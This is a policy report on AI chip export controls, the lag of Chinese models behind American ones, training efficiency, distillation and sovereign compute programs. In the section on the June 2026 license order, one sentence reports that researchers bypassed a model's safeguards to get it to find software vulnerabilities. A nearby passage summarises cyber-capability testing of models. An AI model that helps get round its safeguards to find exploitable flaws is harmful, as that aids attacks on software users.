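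Patel and colleagues consider location tracking technically intractable and easy to bypass. That seems too pessimistic if the aim is to decide which data centers to inspect. A physical inventory revealed that Megaspeed's GPUs were missing, and a list of chips that weren't reporting their location could have shown inspectors where to start. Location checks are much less useful once a chip is in China, where American inspectors can't search for it.

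### Beijing's own limits

By May 2026, the US government had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies. Each can reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). If all ten bought the maximum, they would get the equivalent of 1 million H100s, more than Huawei's output for the year. But James reports that China's government requires the companies to keep most of the chips outside the mainland.

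In *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, sources said that several large internet companies had each received only about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 were still in Hong Kong. An earlier report said that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 in total. Beijing wanted companies to use them for training and to prefer Chinese chips for inference.

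Beijing did something similar in 2025, when it restricted imports of the H20 after Washington lifted its own ban. In both cases, Beijing appears to have been concerned about depending on American technology. But Chinese companies want the chips. By late October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Servers with banned Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan.

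Those prices show that AI chips are scarce in China, but not which government is responsible. If Beijing released the 600,000 H200s, the price of an H200 server would probably fall a lot. The Blackwell price is a better measure of the effect of American controls, because Washington doesn't allow those sales at all.

### Do the controls help China's chipmakers?

Nvidia and other critics argue that the controls speed up the self-sufficiency they are supposed to delay. A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia chips has to buy Huawei's, which gives Huawei money and gives developers a reason to improve Huawei's software. American companies also lose a large market. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent recently ordered more than 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that the rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list price.

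Nvidia's lost sales in China matter less while memory is scarce, because it can sell most of its advanced chips to other buyers. They would matter more if the shortage ended and Huawei, which can't yet meet demand even in China, had used its protected home market to build products that could compete abroad.

Defenders reply that China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. Its first national chip fund dates from 2014, eight years before Washington restricted AI chips. Patel and colleagues argue that selling Nvidia's better chips to China would only meet its needs until its own production caught up. Beijing's refusal to admit H200s supports this view, since it chose to protect Chinese chipmakers when American chips were available. But Washington had just banned the H20 and then allowed it again, so earlier controls may have made Beijing less willing to rely on American suppliers.

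Defenders of the controls have the stronger case for the period up to 2026. Suppose that without controls Chinese companies would have owned a fifth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or 4 million H100e. ChinaTalk estimates the actual figures at 1.8 million inside China and 2.8 million including chips rented abroad. The controls would then have cut the compute inside China by more than half, but the compute available to Chinese companies by only about 30 percent. A lower assumed share would make the controls look less effective.

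SemiAnalysis's counterfactual, in which Huawei makes over 5 million 910Cs in 2026, is less convincing as a measure of the total effect. If Nvidia could sell freely in China, Chinese companies would probably buy fewer of Huawei's chips, and Huawei might not make so many. Adding together the Huawei and Nvidia chips lost to export controls would therefore count some demand twice.

The effect after 2028 is harder to judge. Critics can point to Huawei's rise from almost nothing to the world's fourth-largest buyer of chipmaking equipment in two years, but the AI chip controls may not be the main cause, because the United States had already blacklisted Huawei in 2019. If CXMT beats the forecast of 100,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2028, the controls will have held China back for less time than Epoch AI expects, but that alone wouldn't prove that the controls sped CXMT up.

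A better test would compare equipment that Washington controls with similar equipment that it doesn't. China can still import most of the machines that bond stacked dies together, yet the Chinese company Naura introduced its own version in March 2026. If Chinese companies are replacing uncontrolled machines as quickly as controlled ones, Beijing's industrial policy probably matters more than the controls. One example isn't enough to show this, and Naura may have expected Washington to restrict these machines next.

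The most direct evidence would come from letting Chinese companies choose which chips to buy. DeepSeek returned to Nvidia after failing to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese laboratories still use Nvidia hardware when they can get it. If Beijing opened the market and Huawei's orders and investment then collapsed, critics would be right that the controls had sustained Huawei's chip business. Defenders would be right that self-sufficiency didn't depend on American policy if the state kept paying for Chinese chips anyway.

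## Do countries with more chips build better AI models?

The two countries with the most AI compute also build the best models. The United States has about 72 percent of the world's compute, and Epoch AI finds that American companies developed every model that topped its capabilities index from 2023 through 2025. China is second in both. It has about a seventh as much compute as the United States, but its best models are usually less than a year behind. Among countries with fewer chips, chip count is a poor guide to model quality.

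### How far behind is China?

Estimates from 2026 of how far Chinese models trail the American frontier range from about one month to eight, mostly because they use different tests. The longest estimate comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and concluded that it was about eight months behind.

CAISI gave each model nine sets of tasks in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then estimated each model's ability with a formula from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions:

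chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty of the task − ability of the model))

On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time. To express the gap in months, CAISI looked for when American models had reached DeepSeek's level. They did so in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.

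On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models that were only two months old. CAISI's result is more convincing because CAISI committed to its tests in advance, and two of its nine test sets aren't public, so developers couldn't easily train for them. On one of the private sets, which involves rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. The gap was smaller on a public mathematics test, where V4 Pro scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100.

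Two later Chinese models came closer. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months old. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the US frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) but only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The ECI estimates a model's general ability, adjusting for the difficulty of each test. Artificial Analysis chooses how much each test counts, and gives 58 percent of the weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, where Chinese models do well.

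| Chinese model | Released in 2026 | Method | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April | CAISI's tests | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | June | CAISI's tests | About 6 |
| Kimi K3 | July | ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Kimi K3 | July | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |

The gap also varies by skill. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint British and American test in which models tried to exploit 41 known software flaws. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so in about 20 cases. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average and the best American models completed 28.5.

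News reports often give the gap between US and Chinese models as a percentage. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent. These percentages depend heavily on how hard the tests are. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro was 3 percent behind GPT-5.5 on the mathematics test and 44 percent behind on the programming test.

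A gap in months is easier to interpret than one in points, though it depends on how quickly the leading models are improving. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 ECI points. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI has estimated that the best models' scores have risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate an 8-point gain would take about seven months. The most likely explanation for the shorter four-month gap is that the best models improved faster than usual in early 2026.

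These estimates look back to when American companies reached the current Chinese level. Projecting when Chinese companies will match current American models gives a longer gap. In July, scaling01 projected that Moonshot and Z.ai would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in late December 2026, almost nine months after its April release. All the estimates use release dates, so they miss stronger models that companies are still testing or holding back. American companies have released newer models since July, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that the Chinese lag could reach nine months.

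Chinese AI models still trail US models, by an estimated four to eight months in 2026. The gap averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI, and has probably narrowed a little since.

### Countries that break the pattern

The Gulf states have a much larger share of the world's AI chips than of its leading models. The UAE has up to 600,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) outside its giant planned campus, although some of these may also be planned. If all of them were running, the UAE would have about a third as much compute as there is inside China. But American and Chinese developers account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models, according to a chart by Poleg in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*. The UAE has developed its own language models, including the Falcon series, but none has reached the frontier.

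A country can acquire chips much faster than it can build a company able to train leading models. Many Gulf projects also exist to serve foreign customers. OpenAI will be the user of Stargate UAE, so the models trained there will be American.

France, by contrast, had only about 70,000 AI chips in the clusters Epoch AI surveyed, excluding planned sites, but its company Mistral has competed with much richer rivals. Mistral Medium 3 scored 134.9 on the ECI in May 2025. OpenAI had passed that level with o1-mini in September 2024, so Mistral was about eight months behind, not much worse than the Chinese average. This estimate is rough because Epoch AI's range for Mistral's score runs from 124.9 to 136.5, and GPT-4 was already above the bottom of that range in March 2023. Mistral can also rent chips abroad, which a count of chips in France would miss.

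Individual models break the pattern too. Epoch AI lists estimates of training compute alongside ECI scores.

| Model | Country | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | US | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 138.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.3 |
| Grok 4 | US | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | China | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.3 |
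| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |

xAI used about 100 times as much compute for Grok 4 as Alibaba used for Qwen3, and got a score only two points higher, which is within the margin of error. OpenAI used about an eighth of xAI's total and did better. Epoch AI labels the compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor to restore a neat relationship. The comparison between Grok 3 and R1 is less fair, because R1 reasons at length before it answers and that version of Grok 3 didn't.

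### Why a large compute gap can mean a short lag

A country with an eighth of the compute isn't eight times as far behind in time, because everyone's compute is growing quickly. Better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given result. Multiplying the two growth rates gives the growth of "effective compute", and the lag is the time the leader took to grow from the follower's present level:

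lag in years = ln(compute gap) ÷ ln(yearly compute growth × yearly efficiency growth)

Suppose compute grows fourfold a year in both countries, methods become three times as efficient each year, and both countries get new methods at the same time. Effective compute then grows 12-fold a year. A country with one-eighth as much compute as the other lags by ln 8 ÷ ln 12 = 0.84 years, or about ten months.

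Current growth rates don't change the result much. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), while the world total grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. There is no good current estimate of efficiency growth. The threefold rate comes from research on models released before 2024. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell unusually fast in 2026, which suggests the rate may now be higher.

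| Compute gap | Compute growth a year | Efficiency growth a year | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | 4-fold | 3-fold | 10 months |
| 7-fold | 4-fold | 3-fold | 9 months |
| 7-fold | 2.6-fold | 3-fold | 11 months |
| 7-fold | 4-fold | 10-fold | 6 months |
| 7-fold | 4-fold | None | 17 months |
| 14-fold | 4-fold | 3-fold | 13 months |

Doubling the compute gap from sevenfold to 14-fold adds only about three months to the lag, so the lag is a poor way to detect changes in the compute gap. If American companies keep their methods secret for a time, the lag grows, but by less than the period of secrecy. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, each month of secrecy adds a little under half a month. Six months of secrecy would raise the lag for a sevenfold gap from nine months to 12.

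The lag would also grow if China's compute kept growing more slowly than America's. If American compute grew 2.6-fold a year and Chinese compute 1.9-fold, the compute gap would widen from sevenfold to 18-fold in three years. Assuming efficiency grows threefold a year, the lag would increase from 11 months to 17.

The measured lag of four to eight months is shorter than this calculation predicts, and the discrepancy is larger for individual companies. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If compute grows fourfold and efficiency threefold each year, a tenfold gap gives a lag of 11 months, so Z.ai should have been at least that far behind. In CAISI's tests, it was about six months behind. Effective compute would have to grow 100-fold a year for a tenfold gap to give a six-month lag. More likely, Z.ai and other followers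 have ways to catch up that the formula leaves out.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million bought

The best-known claim of efficiency is that DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, for $5.6 million. DeepSeek got that figure by multiplying 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The number of hours is plausible. Epoch AI estimates that the training took about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would mean the chips ran at about 34 percent of their 16-bit peak.

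But the figure covers only the final training run, not earlier experiments, salaries or the cost of buying the chips. Final runs took between 10 and 23 percent of R&D compute spending at the three companies for which Denain and Wu had figures. If DeepSeek was similar, its R&D compute for V3 cost roughly $24 million to $56 million. That would be about 1 percent or less of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024, though OpenAI's money paid for many models.

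Chinese developers have made real gains in efficiency since then. In a standard language model, a mechanism called attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, which takes about 5 billion comparisons for a text of 100,000 tokens. Comparing each token with only the 2,000 most relevant earlier ones cuts the number to about 200 million, although finding those tokens also takes some work. An analyst quoted in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) said Chinese algorithms of this kind had made the calculations about ten times simpler. He thought a shortage of compute had pushed Chinese developers to find them.

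Mixture-of-experts designs reduce computation even further. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them for each token, which cuts the arithmetic about 27-fold. Cunningham (2026) estimates in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that Kimi K3's pretraining took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a twentieth of the estimate for Grok 4. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much text it used, so Cunningham assumed 35 trillion tokens, the figure for another Chinese model.

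The efficiency extends to the cost of using the models. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests.

### Learning from stronger models

On September 8, 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of buying bulk subscriptions to American models and using the answers to train their own models. Osmonbekov reports that the agencies valued the capabilities taken since 2024 in the billions and said the practice had let DeepSeek understate its training cost. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless". Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already accused Moonshot and others of using millions of exchanges with American models as training data.

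This is a form of distillation. In the original version, the weaker model learns from the probabilities that the stronger model assigns to every possible next token. An outsider usually sees only the stronger model's finished text, but can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's work.

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, can't replace pretraining because it supplies too little data. Ten million exchanges of 5,000 tokens each would supply 50 billion tokens, about 0.14 percent of a 35-trillion-token training set. But developers use far less data in the later stages of training, when a model learns to reason, write code and carry out tasks, and good examples are expensive to produce. A developer that gets these examples from a rival's model avoids much of the cost of experimenting.

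Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation has contributed. Scaling01 found that the leading Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025, despite having less compute. Distillation could explain that, but followers also already know which approaches work, which could explain it too. Scaling01 also points out that developers can train specifically for well-known tests, and that choosing the two fastest-improving Chinese companies exaggerates the trend.

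American companies are now trying to block distillation, which might provide better evidence. If Chinese models fall further behind while Chinese compute keeps increasing at the same rate, distillation was probably important. However, the United States also tightened its rules on renting chips in November 2026, so the two effects may be hard to separate.

Distillation is more useful for catching up with a rival than for overtaking it. A developer that mainly imitates a rival's released models will have trouble surpassing them and will start late on whatever the rival hasn't released.

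### Open weights

A follower can also start from a model that someone else has published. Chinese companies release the weights of many of their best models, often with a description of how they work, so an advance at one company soon reaches the others. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American developers with dozens of Chinese ones. Shared methods explain the number of Chinese developers better than chips do, because those developers have to divide a national total of chips that is already small.

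Open weights matter even more for countries that don't train leading models. At 8 bits per parameter, Kimi K3's weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fit in the memory of 20 H200s. Three ordinary eight-chip servers would leave some room for users' conversations too, so a government with 24 suitable chips could run a model about five months behind the frontier, as measured in July. It would need many more chips to serve a whole country, and it would depend on Moonshot or someone else for the next version.

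### Efficiency helps the leader too

A more efficient method lets developers with little compute reach a level of capability that used to be too expensive for them, and lets developers with a lot of compute reach a level that nobody has reached before. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown pointed this out in 2023, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, and it answers the common argument that efficiency gains are a reason not to count compute.

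Suppose one country has 8 units of compute and another has 1, and a new method makes each unit three times as effective. They now have the equivalent of 24 and 3 units. The follower has improved a lot, but the leader still has eight times as much effective compute. Under the 2022 scaling formula, the follower's reducible loss would be about 38 percent higher than the leader's both before and after the change.

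Pilz, Heim and Brown's argument holds as long as the leader can use the same method. DeepSeek publishes much of its research, so American companies can copy its methods. The argument is weaker if a method works less well at a large scale or if the leader has no reason to use it.

Which effect matters more depends on the purpose of the count. A government worried that a hostile state will build a model able to design weapons should care about the first effect, because efficiency gains keep lowering the compute needed to build such a model. A company competing for customers should care more about who has the best model now, and efficiency gains do less to help a follower in that competition.

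### One large cluster or a large national total?

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas of the Washington think tank CSIS, argues against comparing national chip totals. Harithas contends that China can stay close to the United States with far fewer chips if it gathers enough for one developer to match the largest American training runs.

CSIS projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. (The paper also gives 4.8 million for China in one place, but its components add up to 4.6 million.) These raw counts make the gap look much smaller than it is. The American total is about three times the Chinese one, but American companies owned roughly 13 times as much computing power as Chinese companies officially did.

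CSIS thought China could probably already build a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the size of the largest American one at the time, and might keep up as American clusters grew to several hundred thousand. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is a good test of this because it is one of the largest in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its capacity from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on each building, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and converted that into electrical power for computers. They used Huawei's sales history to estimate which chips were inside.

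The estimate was about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger therefore has more than 100,000 chips, as CSIS expected, but it reached that size in August 2026, about two years after xAI had 100,000 H100s in Memphis. By then xAI, now part of SpaceX, had built Colossus 2, with about 14 times Horinger's computing power. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

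Huawei's Horinger site is unlikely to catch up with xAI's Colossus 2 soon. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will have the equivalent of 141,000 H100 chips in early 2028, while xAI has been aiming for about 1.4 million at Colossus 2. Horinger's chips are also in separate buildings in two zones, and nobody outside Huawei knows whether they can work as a single cluster.

China doesn't seem to be concentrating its compute as CSIS predicted. Horinger had used only about 11 percent of Huawei's 910Cs by August. If national totals kept growing at recent rates, Horinger held about 3 percent of the compute in China, while Colossus 2 held about 4 percent of American compute. CSIS warned that China might hide large clusters in places such as aluminum smelters, and a search of known data center hubs could miss them. The cooling equipment would still be hard to hide from satellites,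 but someone would have to look in the right place.

Epoch AI found that the five leading developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which supports part of the CSIS argument. The rest runs other companies' models, recommendation systems and much else, so much of the American lead doesn't go into frontier models. China could in principle make up for having less compute by giving one developer a larger share of it.

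To match OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, Beijing would have had to give one company almost all the chips inside China. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100e, and ChinaTalk estimated that all the chips inside China amounted to 1.8 million. If OpenAI's compute grows fourfold in 2026 and China's grows 1.9-fold, OpenAI will have about 7 million H100e at the end of the year and China about 3.5 million. Even a company given every chip in China would then have only about half of OpenAI's compute.

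Matching a single training run takes much less compute. If all of Horinger's chips could work together at 30 percent utilization and ran three-quarters of the time, they could pretrain a model like Kimi K3 in about 15 days. Cunningham thinks the final run may use a fifth or less of such a project's compute, so the whole project might take two and a half months or more. This helps explain why Chinese models are only months behind. A few Chinese sites are already large enough to train a model near the frontier. The chip shortage mainly limits how many experiments a company can run, how large its next model can be and how many users it can serve.

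A large cluster doesn't guarantee a leading model. The Chinese delivery company Meituan says it used more than 50,000 Chinese chips to train LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Cunningham considers this technically plausible and estimates that the training took about 10²⁵ FLOP, but outside tests rank the model with small American ones such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. DeepSeek reportedly has about 16,000 Huawei chips, which its founder called equivalent to 4,000 of Nvidia's recent ones. It also has Nvidia chips, and both DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to use Nvidia hardware for their most important training runs.

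xAI owns the world's largest AI data center, but by May 2026 it had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Two months later, xAI had no model that ranked above Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index. Only Anthropic and OpenAI did.

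## What do governments gain by acquiring chips of their own?

Most governments that buy AI chips want computing power that no foreign government can cut off. The fear of a cutoff became much more concrete in June 2026, when the United States briefly stopped foreigners from using two American models. These governments also want machines for their universities and companies, and some want to keep sensitive data in the country or earn a share of a growing industry's income. Most can't expect to build a leading model with the chips they buy.

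### The June 2026 license requirement

On June 12, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the AI developer Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could use the company's newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

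The government acted after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models, including a Chinese model that anyone can download, could find the same vulnerabilities, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result.

The requirement no longer applies. Commerce exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos 5 controls on June 26. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, returned first to a group of American organizations.

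Commerce could issue a similar order, because lifting this one didn't settle whether it was legal. Mayer Brown points out that the order contradicted the department's long-standing position that remote access is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department may not have had that power already. An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

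Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the episode demonstrated a risk that had been only theoretical. The government published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies. France's president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might be switched off overnight.

Having its own chips protects a country from losing access to a model only if it also has the weights of another good one. Domestic chips alone would not have kept Fable 5 running in Paris, because its weights aren't public and a French data center could not have loaded them. Chips protect more against losing rented computing power, which the US government began restricting for Chinese companies in November.

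### Factories

Governments can buy finished accelerators or pay for factories that make chips. The US CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion in incentives for chip factories and equipment. China's three national chip funds, started in 2014, 2019 and 2024, raised about 690 billion yuan, or nearly $100 billion. By 2025, Japan had committed over 1.7 trillion yen to Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 that hopes to mass-produce 2-nanometer chips in 2027. Rapidus made its first trial transistors in July 2025.

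A factory can produce new generations of chips for many years, while an accelerator starts becoming outdated as soon as it arrives. But factories take much longer to pay off and may never do so. Rapidus, for example, is trying to reach the leading edge from nothing in five years, while TSMC's advantage comes largely from decades of practice.

A subsidized factory doesn't add to the country's own chip count, since it sells to whoever pays. Its main security value comes in an emergency. US law, for example, lets the government put its own orders first, but only at factories on American soil.

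### What the accelerator programs have bought

Programs to acquire finished chips vary greatly in size, and the largest targets say the least about what is running.

| Program | Target | Cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | Seven sites, with about 100,000 chips each in the original plan | About €30 billion | Bidding opened in July 2026 |
| South Korea | 260,000 Nvidia GPUs | No official total | No large AI site publicly known by June 2026 |
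| UAE | 5-gigawatt campus | About $148 billion invested in AI at home and abroad since 2024 | Campus unfinished |
| Saudi Arabia | 2.2 gigawatts | Over $100 billion planned | Operating total unclear |
| India | At least 10,000 GPUs | About $1.25 billion for the whole AI mission | About 38,000 GPUs for rent by late 2025 |
| Japan (ABCI 3.0) | 6,128 Nvidia H200s | Part of a wider program | Running since January 2025 |

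The European Union has had the most trouble getting started. It announced the gigafactories in early 2025 and had 76 expressions of interest by June. That month, OpenAI's Stargate data center in Texas received its first chips, and by December it was running an estimated 100,000. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, notes that no gigafactory was under construction by June 2026. The formal call for bids opened on July 30.

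Much of the funding is also uncertain. The EU hopes to raise over €10 billion from public budgets, including those of member states, and another €20 billion from private investors, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. Only about €1 billion had been committed when bidding opened, Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*.

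If all seven sites open with 100,000 chips each, they will have 700,000 in total. Woodward and Rogoyski put xAI's Colossus 2 alone at about 550,000. Europe already has public supercomputers, including Germany's JUPITER, which has about 24,000 Nvidia chips and ranked among the world's ten most powerful systems in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). A second machine of its class, Alice Recoque, is due in 2027.

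Of South Korea's 260,000 chips, about 50,000 will go to the government and the rest to Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver, according to Nvidia's announcement. At the Texas site's rate of a little over 2 kilowatts per chip, the full order will need more than 500 megawatts. A large AI site in South Korea takes about 40 months from approval to operation, so one approved when Nvidia announced the deal in October 2025 would typically open in early 2029. The official who called Korea's AI infrastructure the world's third largest was including these chips, some of which may not have power for years.

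India took a cheaper approach. Private companies own most of the GPUs in its program, so the government loses little if few people want them. The government subsidizes the rent so that researchers and startups pay less than a dollar an hour.

### Who controls a data center

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu's *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty") divides sovereignty over AI compute into three levels: the amount of AI compute on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centers, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. A country can do well at one level and badly at another.

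| What is foreign | What the host state keeps | What a foreign government can cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and their basic software | Its own staff decide what runs | New chips, spare parts and updates |
| The operator as well | Power to tax, regulate or seize the site | The cloud service itself |
| The model as well | The same | The model, even while the chips keep running |

A host government that seized a foreign-run data center would get the machines, but not necessarily the passwords, the software that assigns work to the chips, or the engineers who know the system. The operator's home government can also obtain data from the center without seizing it, because both the United States and China have laws that require their companies to hand over data on request, wherever they store it.

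Hawkins and colleagues counted the AI facilities of nine large cloud providers from the United States, China and Europe. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that these companies had 225 cloud regions, or groups of linked data centers. AI accelerators were available in 132 of these regions, spread across 33 countries. Brazil was the only South American country with an accelerator-equipped region, and South Africa was the only African one. Only the United States, China and a few European countries had such regions run by domestic companies.

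The count shows who has some AI compute but is a poor guide to how much they have. It includes 27 AI regions in the EU and 26 in the United States, although Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the EU's share of high-performance AI compute below 5 percent and the US share at around 75 percent. The researchers also acknowledge that their census misses smaller local providers, which may matter a lot in their home markets.

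*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring size by using investment as a rough proxy for compute. It covers 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion in total. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects but 48 percent by value. Among projects described as serving AI, their share by value was 56 percent.

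The operator is unknown for 36 percent of the total value. American companies operated three-quarters of the rest. Their true share of the total is probably between half and three-quarters, though the data end in the third quarter of 2024, before most of the largest Gulf projects.

Several technology companies now sell "sovereign" packages to meet the demand for control. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* examines those of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, and finds that they give customers more control over infrastructure and data. But the packages can also make it harder to change suppliers. A country that builds on Nvidia's would find it costly to switch to AMD or Intel, according to CIO Dive's summary of the study. OpenAI's package gives customers no further control over the underlying systems.

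Governments can instead insist on local operators. In March 2026 the heads of 25 European cloud companies asked the EU to put ownership and "effective control" requirements into a planned law on cloud and AI (International Center for Law & Economics, *European AI Sovereignty Meets the Silicon Shortage*, 2026). These requirements would protect Europe from an American order to a cloud provider. They would also send business to the companies that asked for them, and European customers would have less compute to choose from until those companies grew.

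A wealthy country that hosts AI chips can still have little freedom. The UAE has spent more than almost any other country, but in return for chips it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

### Why time to power matters more than the price of power

A government can buy chips in months but may need years to connect them to electricity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries over 12 years. They found that time to power, meaning how soon the site can start running, affects the data center's value more than any other outside factor they considered.

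| Change at a 100-megawatt US site | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $550 million |
| Doubling of electricity prices | $441 million |
| Loss of typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

Electricity costs little compared with what the chips earn. The paper puts the site's revenue at nearly $200 million a month, or about $2.4 billion a year. Running 100 megawatts all year takes 876,000 megawatt-hours, which would cost about $70 million at $80 per megawatt-hour, or 3 percent of revenue. A one-year delay costs far less than a year's revenue because the income is mostly postponed.

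The typical wait from project approval to running chips is about 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These figures leave out early planning and land permits, so the full wait is longer. The United States ranks second to the UAE in the model, but a one-year delay would drop it to fifth, and a long war in the Gulf could push the UAE down to sixth. Iran has publicly threatened AI infrastructure in the region, including Stargate UAE.

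The result depends on how much customers will pay for computing time. If rents fell by half, a delay would cost less and electricity costs would matter more. The model also measures what a company would earn, but a public research cluster earns little or nothing. For a government that wants a secure fallback, a year's delay means a year without one, and it is hard to put a monetary value on that loss. The result is therefore most useful for countries trying to attract private investment. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise these countries to shorten waits for permits and grid connections instead of offering subsidies, which have to be very large to change a company's decision.

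American companies can get the best chips but often have to wait for power, which is nearly the opposite of China's problem. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that power plants completed in 2023 typically took about five years to go from requesting a grid connection to starting up, compared with less than two years in 2008. Data center developers increasingly avoid the queue by generating their own power on site. The first phase of Stargate's Texas site had 147 megawatts within 13 months.

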